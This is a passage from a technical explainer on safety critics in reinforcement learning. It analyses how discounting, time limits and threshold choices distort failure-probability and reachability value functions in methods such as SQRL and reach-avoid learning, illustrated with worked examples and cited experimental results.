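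Recording time limits as safe endings gives scores that are too low, and the error is harder to notice. Every safe state in C looks the same, so the critic can learn only one score for all of them. If each timeout has a target of 0, that score settles at the proportion of episodes that end in failure. The engineer can therefore make the system look safer by stopping the recordings earlier. The score is 0.63 with 1,000-step episodes and 0.049, about the same as B's, with 50-step episodes. The correct score is 1 in both cases.

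The remedy is to bootstrap at the time limit, which means using the critic's own estimate for the last state reached in place of the unseen future. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends this whenever the limit is not part of the task. In C, each step then leads either to a failure, with probability 0.1%, or to another state with the same score q. This again gives q = 0.001 + 0.999q, so the score is 1 however short the episodes are. Bootstrapping isn't enough in A if every recording starts at the same point and stops after ten steps, because none of them reaches the failure at step 20. Some recordings have to start later or run longer.

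*Learning to Locomote* found that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved performance, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often. The experiments measured reward, so they show that the error matters in practice but not how much it distorts a safety critic. With the discount factors that Thananjeyan and colleagues used, a mislabelled timeout would mainly affect the last few steps before it.

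Bootstrapping must also use the final state of the episode that just ended. Many training programs run many environments in parallel and reset each one automatically when its episode ends. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library that does this, then returns the first observation of the next episode and stores the old episode's final observation separately. If the code bootstraps from the returned observation, a robot that was about to fall when time ran out gets the low risk estimate of a robot that has just started.

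Some time limits are part of the task. If the operator always switches the robot off after fifty steps, reaching the limit is a safe ending and its target should be 0. C then has a 4.9% chance of failing with fifty steps left and a 1% chance with ten left. The critic needs the remaining time as an input to give different scores to what otherwise looks like the same state, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding it in such cases.

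Recordings may also continue after a failure. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) pretrains a critic on such recordings from several versions of a simulated robot, so that it can adapt quickly to another version. When the robot later learns its task, each violation ends the episode. In the recordings of the four-legged Ant, about 113,000 of 400,000 steps are violations, which suggests that the robot often stayed in violation for a while. The same backup works for both kinds of data because the factor (1 − i) gives every violating step a target of 1 and ignores what follows. If the code left out this factor and relied on violations to end episodes, the critic's value for a permanent violation could be up to 5 at the paper's discount factor of 0.8.

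The factor doesn't help when a fall damages a robot and the state doesn't show the damage. The steps recorded after the fall come from a damaged robot, and a critic trained on them will predict that robot's risks for a healthy one.

If recording stops one step too early, the critic may get no failure signal. Suppose each recorded step contains a state, an action and the next state, and recording stops as soon as the next state is a failure. No step then starts in a failure state. If the code reads the indicator from the starting state, as in the backup above, i(s) = 0 at every step, and a critic that scores every action 0 fits the data perfectly. The programmer can fix this by adding a final step out of the failure state, as Geibel and Wysotzki do, or by reading the indicator from the next state.

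## How discounting turns a failure probability into a look-ahead

Let T be the time of the first failure, and let γᵀ stand for 0 when failure never comes. With a discount factor below 1, the score of a failure-probability critic is the average

Q(s, a) = E[γᵀ].

The discounted value E[γᵀ] is still a probability. Suppose that after every step an operator safely switches the system off with probability 1 − γ, whatever state it is in. The system is still running at the failure step T with probability γᵀ, so E[γᵀ] is the probability that it fails before the operator switches it off, rather than the probability that it ever fails.

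At γ = 0.99, this imaginary switch-off comes after 100 steps on average, and within 69 steps in half of all runs. At γ = 0.9, the average is 10 steps. A real robot may run for much longer, but what happens to it later has little effect on the score.

The table shows the effect on the running example. Solving the backup q = γ(0.001 + 0.999q) gives C's score, q = 0.001γ/(1 − 0.999γ).

| Future | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
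|---|---|---|---|
| A: certain failure at step 20 | 1 | 0.818 | 0.122 |
| B: 5% chance of failure at step 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| C: 0.1% chance at every step | 1 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| D: near miss at step 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.1 rejects A and accepts B and D in all three columns. It rejects C only in the γ = 1 column. With either discount, C is certain to fail eventually but passes at every step until it does, because its safe states all have the same score. This threshold would reject C only if γ were above about 0.991.

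Discounting also changes which of B and C looks worse. C scores higher than B at γ = 0.99 but lower at γ = 0.9. Their scores are equal at about γ = 0.981, where the imaginary switch-off comes after 53 steps on average. C's accumulated chance of failure overtakes B's at close to the same point, after 52 steps.

### How far ahead a threshold reaches

A failure that is certain to come at step k scores γᵏ, so it passes a threshold ε when γᵏ ≤ ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln γ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

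k ≥ ln ε / ln γ.

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the right side is 229.1, so the critic rejects an action that leads to certain failure 229 steps later but accepts one that does so 230 steps later. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 21.9 steps, so the critic only just rejects A, whose failure comes at step 20.

The discount factor affects the look-ahead more than the threshold does. At γ = 0.99, cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the look-ahead from 229 steps to 458. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it ten times as long.

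For uncertain failures, the threshold limits probability and distance together. Every failure within n steps contributes at least γⁿ to the average, so a score of at most ε guarantees that

P(failure within n steps) ≤ ε/γⁿ.

The table gives this limit for ε = 0.1.

| Period | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 14.3% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| 5 steps | 59.5% | 16.9% | 10.5% |
| 10 steps | no limit | 28.7% | 11.1% |
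| 20 steps | no limit | 82.3% | 12.2% |
| 100 steps | no limit | no limit | 27.3% |

A threshold of 0.1 means roughly "at most a 10% chance of failure" over the next twenty steps when γ = 0.99, but when γ = 0.7 it doesn't mean that even for the next step.

The figure of 229 steps applies to a single certain failure, and it overstates how far ahead the critic looks when the danger is spread over time. C has a 20% chance of failing within 229 steps, so a critic that predicted the undiscounted probability over that period would reject it. C's discounted score of 0.090 equals its chance of failing within about 94 steps.

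A score also says something about how long the system will last. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter with a reward of 1 for each safe step and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) at failure. The discounted total for a run is (1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so the filter's value determines E[γᵀ]. The paper uses this to prove a lower bound on the expected time to failure. In terms of a failure-probability critic, the bound is

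E[T] ≥ ln Q / ln γ.

An action that scores 0.1 at γ = 0.99 therefore has an expected time to failure of at least 229 steps. But many early failures can still occur when the average is high. If an action leads to failure on the next step in 10% of cases and after 10,000 steps in the rest, its expected time to failure is about 9,000 steps, and it scores 0.099, which passes a threshold of 0.1.

A designer can also choose the look-ahead directly. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts the probability of staying safe over the next H steps, where the designer sets H. It learns from simulated runs labeled by whether a violation followed within H steps. An operator can therefore see what period the score covers. Unless the label discount is 1, training still gives later violations less weight, so the score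 may overstate safety when violations tend to come late in the period.

### SQRL and its seven-step blind spot

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), trains an agent in two phases. In pre-training, the agent learns an easier version of the task in a setting where failures do no serious harm, such as a simulation. In fine-tuning, it learns a harder version while the critic blocks dangerous actions from the start. A failure ends the episode in both phases, and the critic uses the backup from the previous section.

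SQRL sets the policy's probability to zero for every action that scores above the threshold ε_safe and scales up the rest to sum to 1. In practice, it draws several candidate actions, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the others according to the policy's probabilities. If all of them are above it, SQRL takes the one with the lowest score. During pre-training, it favours actions that score just below the threshold, because they are the most informative about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

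At the default settings, γ_safe = 0.7 and ε_safe = 0.1, the critic blocks an action that is certain to cause failure in six steps, which scores 0.118, but allows one that is certain to cause failure in seven, which scores 0.082. In the running example, A's certain crash twenty steps away would score 0.0008 and B's 5% risk on the next step would score 0.035, so the critic would rate B as more than forty times as dangerous as A.

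The paper says the critic estimates the "true probability" of future failure, but shortly afterwards calls the same quantity a discounted probability. Only the second description fits these settings. Luo and colleagues, who use the same backup, call it the "discounted future probability" of a violation.

By Lemma 1 in the paper, a policy restricted to allowed actions has a discounted failure probability of at most ε_safe. This holds because the policy's score in any state is the average score of the actions it might take, and an average of numbers that are all at most ε_safe can't exceed ε_safe. Because the guarantee applies to the discounted probability, a policy that is certain to fail in seven steps meets it with the default settings.

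The lemma rests on four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues make for the analysis but not for their experiments:

- The critic's scores are exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that occur in fine-tuning.
- An action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε_safe.
- In every state that is not yet a failure, some action has a chance of leading to another such state.

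The last assumption is too weak for the argument. An action with a 50% chance of immediate failure satisfies it, yet the critic would block that action. If every other action is worse, the critic blocks them all. The program then takes the lowest-scoring action anyway, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The implementation also departs from the theory in how it computes the training target. The lemma applies to a critic that predicts failures under the restricted policy, which avoids blocked actions, but the program draws the next action in the target from the unrestricted policy. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that early in training the critic rates most actions as likely to fail and would wrongly reject many safe ones. The resulting score estimates the risk for an agent acting without the critic. If the critic prevents accidents, this raises the score above the protected agent's real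 chance of failing, while discounting lowers the score. An engineer who reads a score of 0.1 therefore can't tell whether that chance is above or below 10%.

SQRL worked well as a filter in simulation. On the task with the two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time during fine-tuning. A four-legged robot that had learned to move at 0.3 metres per second fell around 5% of the time while learning to move at 0.4. The same learning algorithm without a safety critic fell about three times as often. In the third task, a five-fingered hand with 24 joints had to turn a cube further than in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the version without a critic turned it more successfully, and Srinivasan and colleagues consider the critic overly cautious here.

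The walking robot's episodes last 500 steps, but the default settings block even a failure that is certain only when it is at most six steps away. That was evidently enough to prevent most falls. These results support using the discounted score as a warning signal, but they don't show that 0.1 is a limit on the probability of failure.

On the lava task, agents consistently took the detour at a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge at 0.2 over several trials, so the threshold does control how much risk the agent accepts. At this task's discount factor of 0.65, the lower threshold blocks actions that are certain to lead to failure within six steps, and the higher one blocks those certain to lead to failure within three. The higher threshold also allows actions with up to a 31% chance of failure on the next step. Srinivasan and colleagues show the agents' paths but don't report how often each agent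 fell into the lava, so this test can't confirm their description of 0.2 as a maximum failure probability either.

They tune both the threshold and the discount factor γ for each task. They do this during pre-training because trying out settings on the final task would be dangerous. The resulting threshold is tuned for a particular γ, so using it with a critic that has a different discount factor changes what it permits.

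### When a short look-ahead is enough

A filter needs to predict a failure only early enough for the agent to avoid it. If a car needs 30 steps to stop, the filter must reject driving further once the wall is 30 steps away. Rejecting it at 200 steps would prevent no additional crashes and would keep the car off much of the road.

For a system that needs m steps to recover, the critic must give a certain failure m steps away a score above ε, which requires

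γ > ε^(1/m).

With ε = 0.1, the car needs a discount factor γ above 0.926. A robot that can recover in five steps needs only 0.63, so SQRL's default of 0.7 would be enough. The car needs a higher γ if the continuation policy might still avoid the crash. If that policy would brake in time in half of all cases, the critic's score is half as large and γ must be above 0.948.

This defence of discounting depends on knowing how quickly the system can recover. In a chemical plant, an operator might start an unstoppable reaction that causes an explosion an hour later. With one decision per second, the failure is 3,600 steps away, and γ would have to be above 0.9993. The defence also doesn't apply to C, where there is no last chance to recover and the danger comes from continuing to run at all.

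Discounting also has the advantage of distinguishing urgent dangers from distant ones. Without it, every action that leads to certain failure scores 1, so an agent with no safe option left has no reason to prefer one action to another. With a discount, the action that tends to postpone the failure scores lowest, and the delay may give a person time to intervene.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) applies the discount to safe arrival instead of failure. It trains a backup policy to bring a system into a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe forever. In a system without randomness, a safe arrival after N steps has value βᴺ, where β is the discount factor, so the best policy is the fastest safe one. As β approaches 1, the value approaches 1 for every state from which the system arrives safely, and the preference for speed disappears.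 Speed matters because the paper's safety filter counts a state as recoverable only if the backup policy reaches the region within a fixed time. The filter provides the formal guarantee, and the discounted value only helps to train a good backup policy.

A lower discount factor also makes the critic easier to train. Srinivasan and colleagues say they use it to limit how far the failure signal spreads back through earlier states. Errors spread back in the same way. If a critic's scores differ from their backed-up values by up to 0.01, they can be wrong by up to 0.01/(1 − γ). That is 0.033 at γ = 0.7, but at γ = 0.99 it is 1, the entire range of possible scores. With a threshold of 0.1, an error of 0.033 is tolerable, but an error of 1 could make the check meaningless. The Recovery RL experiments are consistent with this, since high discount factors blurred the difference between safe and unsafe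 states.

The exact discount factor doesn't always matter much. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* tested values of 0.98 and 0.995 on CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and found no significant effect on the reward or the number of failures. A pole that starts to tip falls quickly, so both values probably give a long enough look-ahead. The result may not hold for systems where failures take longer to develop.

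### Dividing the discount out again

If discounting helps training but distorts the probability, one option is to correct the score afterwards. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. The agent must succeed with probability at least p while keeping its costs as low as possible.

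The simplest critic they consider has the value 1 at the goal, 0 in an unsafe state and γ times the average next value everywhere else. It works like a failure-probability critic but predicts success. Discounting again makes the value too low, which would understate the risk if the critic predicted failure. Here, the true probability of success is at least as high as the value, so a value above p proves that the agent meets the requirement.

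The proof is of little use for long tasks. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 90% of runs, always after 200 steps. At γ = 0.99, its value is 0.9 × 0.134, or about 0.12, so the agent appears to miss even a 50% requirement. Raising γ reduces the problem but can make training harder. Pan and colleagues used 0.999 for their reach-avoid critic, while the methods they compared it with did significantly worse at 0.999 than at 0.99.

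Their correction starts from the fact that the discounted value is a product:

E[γᵀ] = P(success) × φ, where φ = E[γᵀ | success].

T is the time at which the agent reaches the goal, and γᵀ counts as 0 in unsuccessful runs. The compensation factor φ is the average discount over successful runs only. In the example φ is 0.134, and dividing the value by it recovers the 90% probability. A separate network learns φ from successful runs only. If a run reaches the goal in T steps, the training target for the state at step t is γᵀ⁻ᵗ. Because the network's estimate can be wrong, the corrected number may exceed the true probability, and Pan and colleagues point out that it is no longer a certified bound.

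They tested the correction on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent has to cross ice without falling into a hole. They plotted the true probability of success against the estimates with and without φ, and describe the corrected estimate as substantially less conservative and better calibrated. They don't give a number for the remaining error, so the result shows an improvement but not how far an operator could rely on the corrected probability.

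In the larger control tasks, Pan and colleagues replace the simple critic because it gets no signal until the agent reaches the goal. Their replacement combines maximum and minimum operations with a signal that can vary along the way. With the compensation factor in both versions, success rates on four tasks were 32% to 47% with the simple critic and 78% to 94% with the replacement. Including the factor lowered costs while the success rate stayed high.

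However, the replacement makes the correction less exact because it counts a failure as the negative of a success. If the next step from a state leads to the goal with probability 90% and to an unsafe state with probability 10%, the critic's value, with its sign and scale adjusted, is γ(0.9 − 0.1). Dividing by φ, which is γ here, removes the discount but not the subtraction, so the result is 80% instead of 90%.

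The same division would work in principle for a failure-probability critic:

P(failure) = Q(s, a) / E[γᵀ | failure].

For C at γ = 0.99, both numbers on the right are 0.090, so the quotient is 1, the correct failure probability. But a network could learn this factor only from runs that fail, which a safety critic is meant to make rare. The recordings would also have to include late failures. If C's recordings stop after 50 steps, they contain only early failures, whose average discount is 0.78. Dividing 0.090 by 0.78 gives a failure probability of 11%.

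Division also magnifies any error in the score. When failures typically come 20 steps later, the factor at γ = 0.99 is 0.82, so an error of 0.01 in the score barely grows. At SQRL's default of γ = 0.7, the factor is 0.0008, and the same error grows to 12.5, even though the quantity being estimated can't exceed 1.

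## Predicting the worst margin with a maximum

A worst-case critic predicts the highest margin h that the system will reach. In a system without randomness, the agent's actions fully determine the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that it passes through, and the best it can achieve is

V(s₀) = min over action sequences of max{h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …}.

No action can change the present margin h(s₀), so we can take it out of the minimum. What remains is the same problem started one step later, which gives the backup

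V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}.

The score of a single action is Q(s, a) = max{h(s), V(s′)}. The minimum in V means that this score is for taking the action and then behaving as safely as possible.

If the agent's later actions cannot change what follows, future A scores +1 and future D scores −0.05. A's score is the same whether its failure lasts one step or forever, because a maximum depends only on the worst moment. B and C involve chance, which this backup does not yet handle.

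### Why zero marks the boundary

Suppose h is positive in every failure state and zero or negative everywhere else. Then V(s) ≤ 0 exactly when s is in the safe set.

If some behaviour avoids failure forever, every margin along the way is at most zero, so the largest is too, and V(s) ≤ 0. Conversely, if V(s) ≤ 0, the backup implies that h(s) ≤ 0, so the system has not failed, and that some action leads to a state with V(s′) ≤ 0. The same holds in that state, so the agent can keep choosing such actions and never fail.

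The second half of the argument also shows that a filter can accept only actions with Q(s, a) ≤ 0 and never run out of them, because each accepted action leads to a state that again has an acceptable action. This holds if the scores are exact and the system starts in the safe set. A filter with a threshold on failure probability, such as SQRL's, can run out of allowed actions.

### Buffers and the units of h

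A threshold of −0.1 accepts an action only if the system can stay at least 0.1 units of h away from failure. It therefore rejects D, which comes within 0.05 of failure. If h is a distance in metres, the buffer is ten centimetres. The buffer can also compensate for errors in the critic. If no score is more than 0.1 too low, every accepted action has a true score of at most zero. A threshold of +0.1 permits violations up to a depth of 0.1.

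The threshold needed for a given buffer depends on the scale of h. If an engineer switches from metres to centimetres, every score becomes 100 times larger, and the threshold for a ten-centimetre buffer changes from −0.1 to −10. A threshold of zero stays the same. More generally, any change to h that preserves the order of the margins and keeps zero at zero changes the scores but not the safe set or the ranking of actions.

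El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, use a margin that no longer measures distance directly. Their simulated car has to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. With the sign reversed so that higher means more dangerous, the margin is

h = −tanh((d² − 0.5²)/10),

where d is the car's distance from the obstacle's centre and tanh is a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Half a metre from the obstacle's edge, the margin is −0.075. At one and a half metres it is −0.36, nearly five times as large for three times the distance. An engineer who wants a buffer in metres has to convert it through this formula first.

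Scale also matters when h combines several constraints. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021), one simulated car chases another inside a circular arena. The fleeing car's margin is the larger of how far it is beyond the arena's edge and how far it is inside the other car's capture range. Both are lengths, so the same buffer suits both. If a designer combined metres with degrees of tilt in this way, a threshold of −0.1 would require ten centimetres of clearance but only a tenth of a degree.

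### Why learning needs a discount

The correct value function is a fixed point of the undiscounted backup, but Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that suitable constants are fixed points too. If no margin is above 1 and the critic starts with a value of 5 everywhere, the backup gives max{h, 5} = 5, so the critic keeps predicting failure from every state.

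Starting every value at zero also fails, because the maximum then can't be negative and the critic never learns that a safe state has any clearance. The classical method avoids this by starting from V = h. After k backups, V is the lowest worst margin the agent can achieve over the next k steps. But a neural network starts with roughly arbitrary values, and even on a grid the calculation must restart from h whenever the model of the system changes.

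A discount factor γ below 1 can make the backup a contraction, so that repeated updates converge to the same values from any initial estimate. Multiplying two estimates of the future value by γ shrinks the difference between them, and taking the maximum of each with the same margin never increases that difference.

Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a double integrator, a point that moves along a line while the agent controls its acceleration. The agent had to keep the position between 0 and 4 and the speed at or below 3. Their discounted method reached the same solution, to within 0.0003, from an all-zero start as from the usual one. The undiscounted method failed from the all-zero start.

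Being free to choose the start can also save time. Akametalu and colleagues first solved the problem on a coarser grid, then used that solution as the start on a grid of 160 by 160 points. This cut the total computing time from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds. In the aircraft pursuit game from Mitchell and colleagues, however, the time on the finest grid fell only from 352 to 351 seconds.

### Averaging over a random stopping time

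Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted backup for learning safety values. With higher scores meaning more danger, it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}.

Discounting is usually interpreted as ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after each step, like the imaginary switch-off in the previous section. The critic then predicts the worst margin before the episode ends, averaged over the possible ending times.

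In future A, the episode reaches the failure with probability γ²⁰ and has a worst margin of +1. Otherwise it ends earlier, with a worst margin of −1. The score is therefore

γ²⁰ − (1 − γ²⁰) = 2γ²⁰ − 1.

This score is 0.64 at γ = 0.99 but −0.76 at γ = 0.9. At the lower discount factor, a threshold of zero accepts a system that is certain to fail. At γ = 0.99, the same error occurs when the failure is 69 or more steps away. If the margin at failure is only +0.1, the score k steps before failure is 1.1γᵏ − 1, which is already negative at ten steps.

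In general, suppose the margin is −m until the failure and +p once the system has failed. The score is positive only if

γᵏ > m/(m + p).

Multiplying all margins by the same positive number doesn't change how early the critic warns of a failure, but changing only the safe margins does. If an engineer sets every safe margin below −0.1 to exactly −0.1 and leaves the failure margin at +1, the critic at γ = 0.99 warns of a certain failure 238 steps ahead instead of 68, but it can no longer distinguish between clearances greater than 0.1. If the engineer sets all safe margins to 0, the score becomes γᵏ, which is also what a discounted failure-probability critic gives.

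The averaging does the most harm at the edge of the safe set. Suppose a car brakes one step too late and overruns a line by a few centimetres. The margin at failure is barely positive, and the critic averages it with the negative margins of all the episodes that stop earlier, so the score can be negative. A filter with a threshold of zero would then let the car pass the last point where braking could still prevent the failure. A higher γ narrows the band of misjudged states, but some can remain for any γ below 1.

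The interpretation as an average is exact for A but not for every system. The backup compares the present margin with the average of the later worst margins, whereas a true average would compare the margins separately for each stopping time. If the margins are 0, then −1, then +1 from the third state onward, the backup at γ = 0.9 gives a score of 0.72, which is again too low, while the average worst margin is 0.81.

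### Shifting the margins before discounting

Akametalu and colleagues wanted later events to count for less, but found a problem with multiplying later margins by γᵗ. Multiplying a negative margin by a number below 1 moves it towards zero, so a large clearance far in the future would look like a near miss.

Their solution is to add a constant L to every margin, large enough that none is negative, and to subtract it again at the end. For a given sequence of states, the score is

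Z = max over t of γᵗ(h(sₜ) + L) − L.

With L = 1, A again scores 2γ²⁰ − 1, so this form makes the same error as the averaging one. Its look-ahead depends on L, because a failure k steps away with margin p scores above zero only if γᵏ > L/(L + p). With L = 10, p = 1 and γ = 0.99, an inevitable failure scores above zero only if it is at most nine steps away. Akametalu and colleagues explain that L is usually the largest margin, in absolute value, anywhere in the region under study. An engineer who enlarges that region may therefore raise L and shorten the look-ahead without noticing.

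They acknowledge that no single threshold on Z gives the exact safe set, but they prove limits on both sides. A threshold of zero rejects only states from which failure is unavoidable, though it misses some of them. If the worst moment always comes within K steps, rejecting every score at or above

−L(1 − γᴷ)

catches every doomed state but also rejects some safe ones. With L = 1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is −0.18 for K = 20 and −0.63 for K = 100. The second value rejects even a robot that always keeps a clearance of 0.5.

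For the double integrator, Akametalu and colleagues compared these two boundaries with the exact safe set. The true boundary lay between them, and halving the discount rate brought them closer to it. In the pursuit game, every state that a threshold of zero marked as unsafe was truly unsafe, as the theory predicts.

### Keeping the sign

El-Hajj and colleagues leave out the shift. In the danger convention, their backup for discrete steps is

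V(s) = max{h(s), γ min over a of V(s′)}.

The discounted value function is the maximum of γᵗh(sₜ) over a given sequence of states. Since γᵗ is positive, discounting can't turn a positive margin into a negative one. For A, the maximum is γ²⁰, which is above zero for every γ between 0 and 1. The function comes from earlier work by Choi and colleagues. El-Hajj and colleagues derived the backup and proved that it is a contraction with that function as its only fixed point.

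However, the score no longer shows how much clearance a safe state has. If all margins are negative, the discounted margins approach zero, so their least upper bound over an unlimited future is zero. The table compares the scores, where "constant clearance" means a system whose margin is always −1.

| Backup | γ | A: certain failure at step 20 | D: near miss at step 20 | Constant clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
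| No discount | 1 | +1 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Averaging, or shifting with L = 1 | 0.99 | +0.64 | −0.22 | −1 |
| Averaging, or shifting with L = 1 | 0.9 | −0.76 | −0.88 | −1 |
| Sign-preserving | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign-preserving | 0.9 | +0.12 | 0 | 0 |

With the averaging and shifted forms, discounting also hides the near miss in D. A threshold of −0.1 rejects D without a discount but accepts it at γ = 0.99. The sign-preserving form can't enforce a buffer because its scores are never below zero, so a negative threshold would reject every action.

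A threshold of zero is fragile too, because a learned critic whose estimates are slightly too high in a safe state will reject every action in that state. In practice, an engineer would need a small positive threshold ε. The critic then misses any failure for which pγᵏ ≤ ε, where p is the margin at failure. With p = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it detects failures up to 229 steps ahead, like the failure-probability critic with the same settings. With p = 0.1, it misses even a failure on the next step. The scale of h, which didn't matter at a threshold of zero, now determines which failures the critic detects.

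El-Hajj and colleagues use negative values to mean that the system can reach a target set, but they give the test for reaching it as V ≤ 0 in one place and V < 0 in another. Only V < 0 works over an unlimited future, because states from which the system can never reach the target also have a value of zero.

They also define a version with a time limit, in which a safe state's score keeps part of its clearance. A margin of −1 throughout 100 steps gives a score of −0.37 at γ = 0.99. The critic needs the remaining time as an input, and its score doesn't cover what happens after the limit.

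El-Hajj and colleagues tested the version without a time limit on two small systems. For a double integrator that had to reach a target, they compared the learned values with a numerical solution and found small differences across the state space. They couldn't use this test to check the boundary of the reachable set, because the system can reach the target from every state. The second test used the car and obstacle described above, with the car driving at a constant speed and able only to steer. The boundary where the learned value reaches zero closely matched the one from an undiscounted calculation, though they show the match only in a figure and don't measure it.

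The car test is also easy. At 1 metre per second and a maximum turning rate of 1 radian per second, a car that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it within about a second. Discounting over one second multiplies the margin by 0.37, so the danger signal remains fairly strong. If the failure were ten seconds away, less than 0.00005 of the margin would remain, and a small error in the network could hide it.

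The contraction proof doesn't cover the network. El-Hajj and colleagues explain that fitting a network after each backup may undo the contraction, and they leave open whether training converges. In their experiments, they also computed the backups from a known model of the system, which a learning agent often lacks.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, criticise putting a discount directly into a maximum or minimum backup. They argue that this may restore the contraction but needn't preserve the exact reachable set, because late events count for less. The criticism applies to the averaging and shifted forms, but not to the later sign-preserving backup from the same group at Delft University of Technology, because that backup reduces the size of late failures without changing their sign.

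Their alternative replaces the maximum with a sum. The cost is zero outside the set of interest and has a fixed sign inside it, so discounting can't cancel it. In the safety case, the total is positive if failure is unavoidable and zero if the agent can avoid it, which makes this a cost critic with a budget of zero. The sum and the maximum therefore agree on whether a deterministic system can stay safe. They differ once the threshold is above zero, because the sum depends on how long a failure lasts and the maximum depends on how far the system goes past the safety limit.

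Solanki and colleagues also describe a method by Li and colleagues for tasks that combine a goal with a safety constraint. The method certifies the result after learning, so the guarantee doesn't rest on the network's accuracy alone. Its value function is a contraction and is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steeply it can change between neighbouring states. For the sign-preserving value over an unlimited future, El-Hajj and colleagues can prove such a limit only if the discount rate is at least as high as the rate at which small differences between states can grow.

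### Why a goal reverses the error

Hsu and colleagues use the averaging approach for reach-avoid problems, in which an agent has to reach a goal without failing on the way. They add a second margin, ℓ(s), which is negative at the goal and positive elsewhere. Without a discount, the backup is

V(s) = max{h(s), min{ℓ(s), min over a of V(s′)}}.

The inner minimum is negative if the agent is at the goal or can still get there safely. The outer maximum makes the value positive if the agent has failed first. A value of zero or less therefore means that the agent can complete the task safely. The discounted version is

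V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ℓ(s), h(s)} + γ max{h(s), min{ℓ(s), min over a of V(s′)}}.

Suppose an agent reaches the goal after 20 steps and never comes near failure. Let ℓ be +1 before the goal and −1 at it, and let h be −1 throughout. The score is 1 − 2γ²⁰, the negative of A's score in the averaging form. The critic accepts the plan at γ = 0.99, where the score is −0.64, but rejects it at γ = 0.9, where the score is +0.76, even though the plan is certain to succeed.

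Discounting makes the reach-avoid critic cautious and the avoid-only critic optimistic because it gives more weight to episodes that stop early, which the two critics score differently. The reach-avoid critic gives a positive score to an agent that has not yet reached the goal, because its task is incomplete, while the avoid-only critic gives a negative score to an agent that has not yet failed. Pan and colleagues' discounted probability of success is cautious for the same reason as the reach-avoid critic.

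Hsu and colleagues prove that for any γ below 1, every state with a discounted value of zero or less belongs to the true reach-avoid set. Raising γ never removes a state from this group, and under mild conditions the group grows towards the whole set as γ approaches 1. If the values are exact, an engineer can therefore start with a low γ and gradually raise it, making the critic less cautious without ever accepting a state from which the system cannot reach its target safely.

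However, the guarantee ends at the goal. A state can pass the test even if failure is unavoidable after the agent reaches the goal. For lasting safety, the designer has to choose a goal region where a known controller can keep the system safe forever, as Yun and colleagues do with their backup policy.

In their first test, Hsu and colleagues steered a point, which moves steadily upwards, around three obstacles to a target. When they stored a separate value for each cell of a grid, the accepted region always stayed inside the true one and grew towards it as γ rose. With a neural network, the accepted region was mostly inside, with some errors near the boundary. Starting with a γ as high as 0.99 made learning extremely slow, so they raised γ gradually during training.

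In harder problems, they compared the network's predictions with what happened when the learned policy ran in simulation. A false success means the critic predicted a safe arrival but the policy failed. A false failure is the opposite.

| System | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
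| Game between two cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The theorem rules out false successes when the values are exact and the policy is optimal. With neural networks, false successes were more common than false failures in all four tests, so the discount's bias toward caution didn't offset the errors of the learned critic and policy.

Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on the network's output alone. Before the agent executes an action, the software simulates the learned policy from the state the action would lead to, and accepts the action only if the simulated run succeeds. For the two single cars, this check removed all false successes by construction, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%. The check requires a simulator that is accurate and fast enough to use while the system is running.

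Simulation is less reliable when there is an opponent. In the game between two cars, the attacker must reach a target before the defender catches it. Hsu and colleagues let the attacker follow its learned policy and tried 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of steering commands for the defender. At least one sequence won for the defender in 33% of the sampled starting states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender. In one example, the learned defender lost by chasing the attacker immediately, but the defender in the search won by blocking the way to the target. Hsu and colleagues think the attacker might still have been able to reach the target, but the defender's unusual moves led to a situation that was rare in training, where the network's values were inaccurate.

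## When outcomes are random: worst case, average and probability

The maximum backup assumes that an action leads to one known next state. In future B, the same action leads to failure in 5% of cases and to lasting safety in the rest, so the backup needs a rule for combining two next values. Taking the higher value gives B a score of +1. Averaging them gives 0.05 × (+1) + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9. A threshold of zero rejects B under the first rule and accepts it under the second, although engineers might call either one a worst-case critic.

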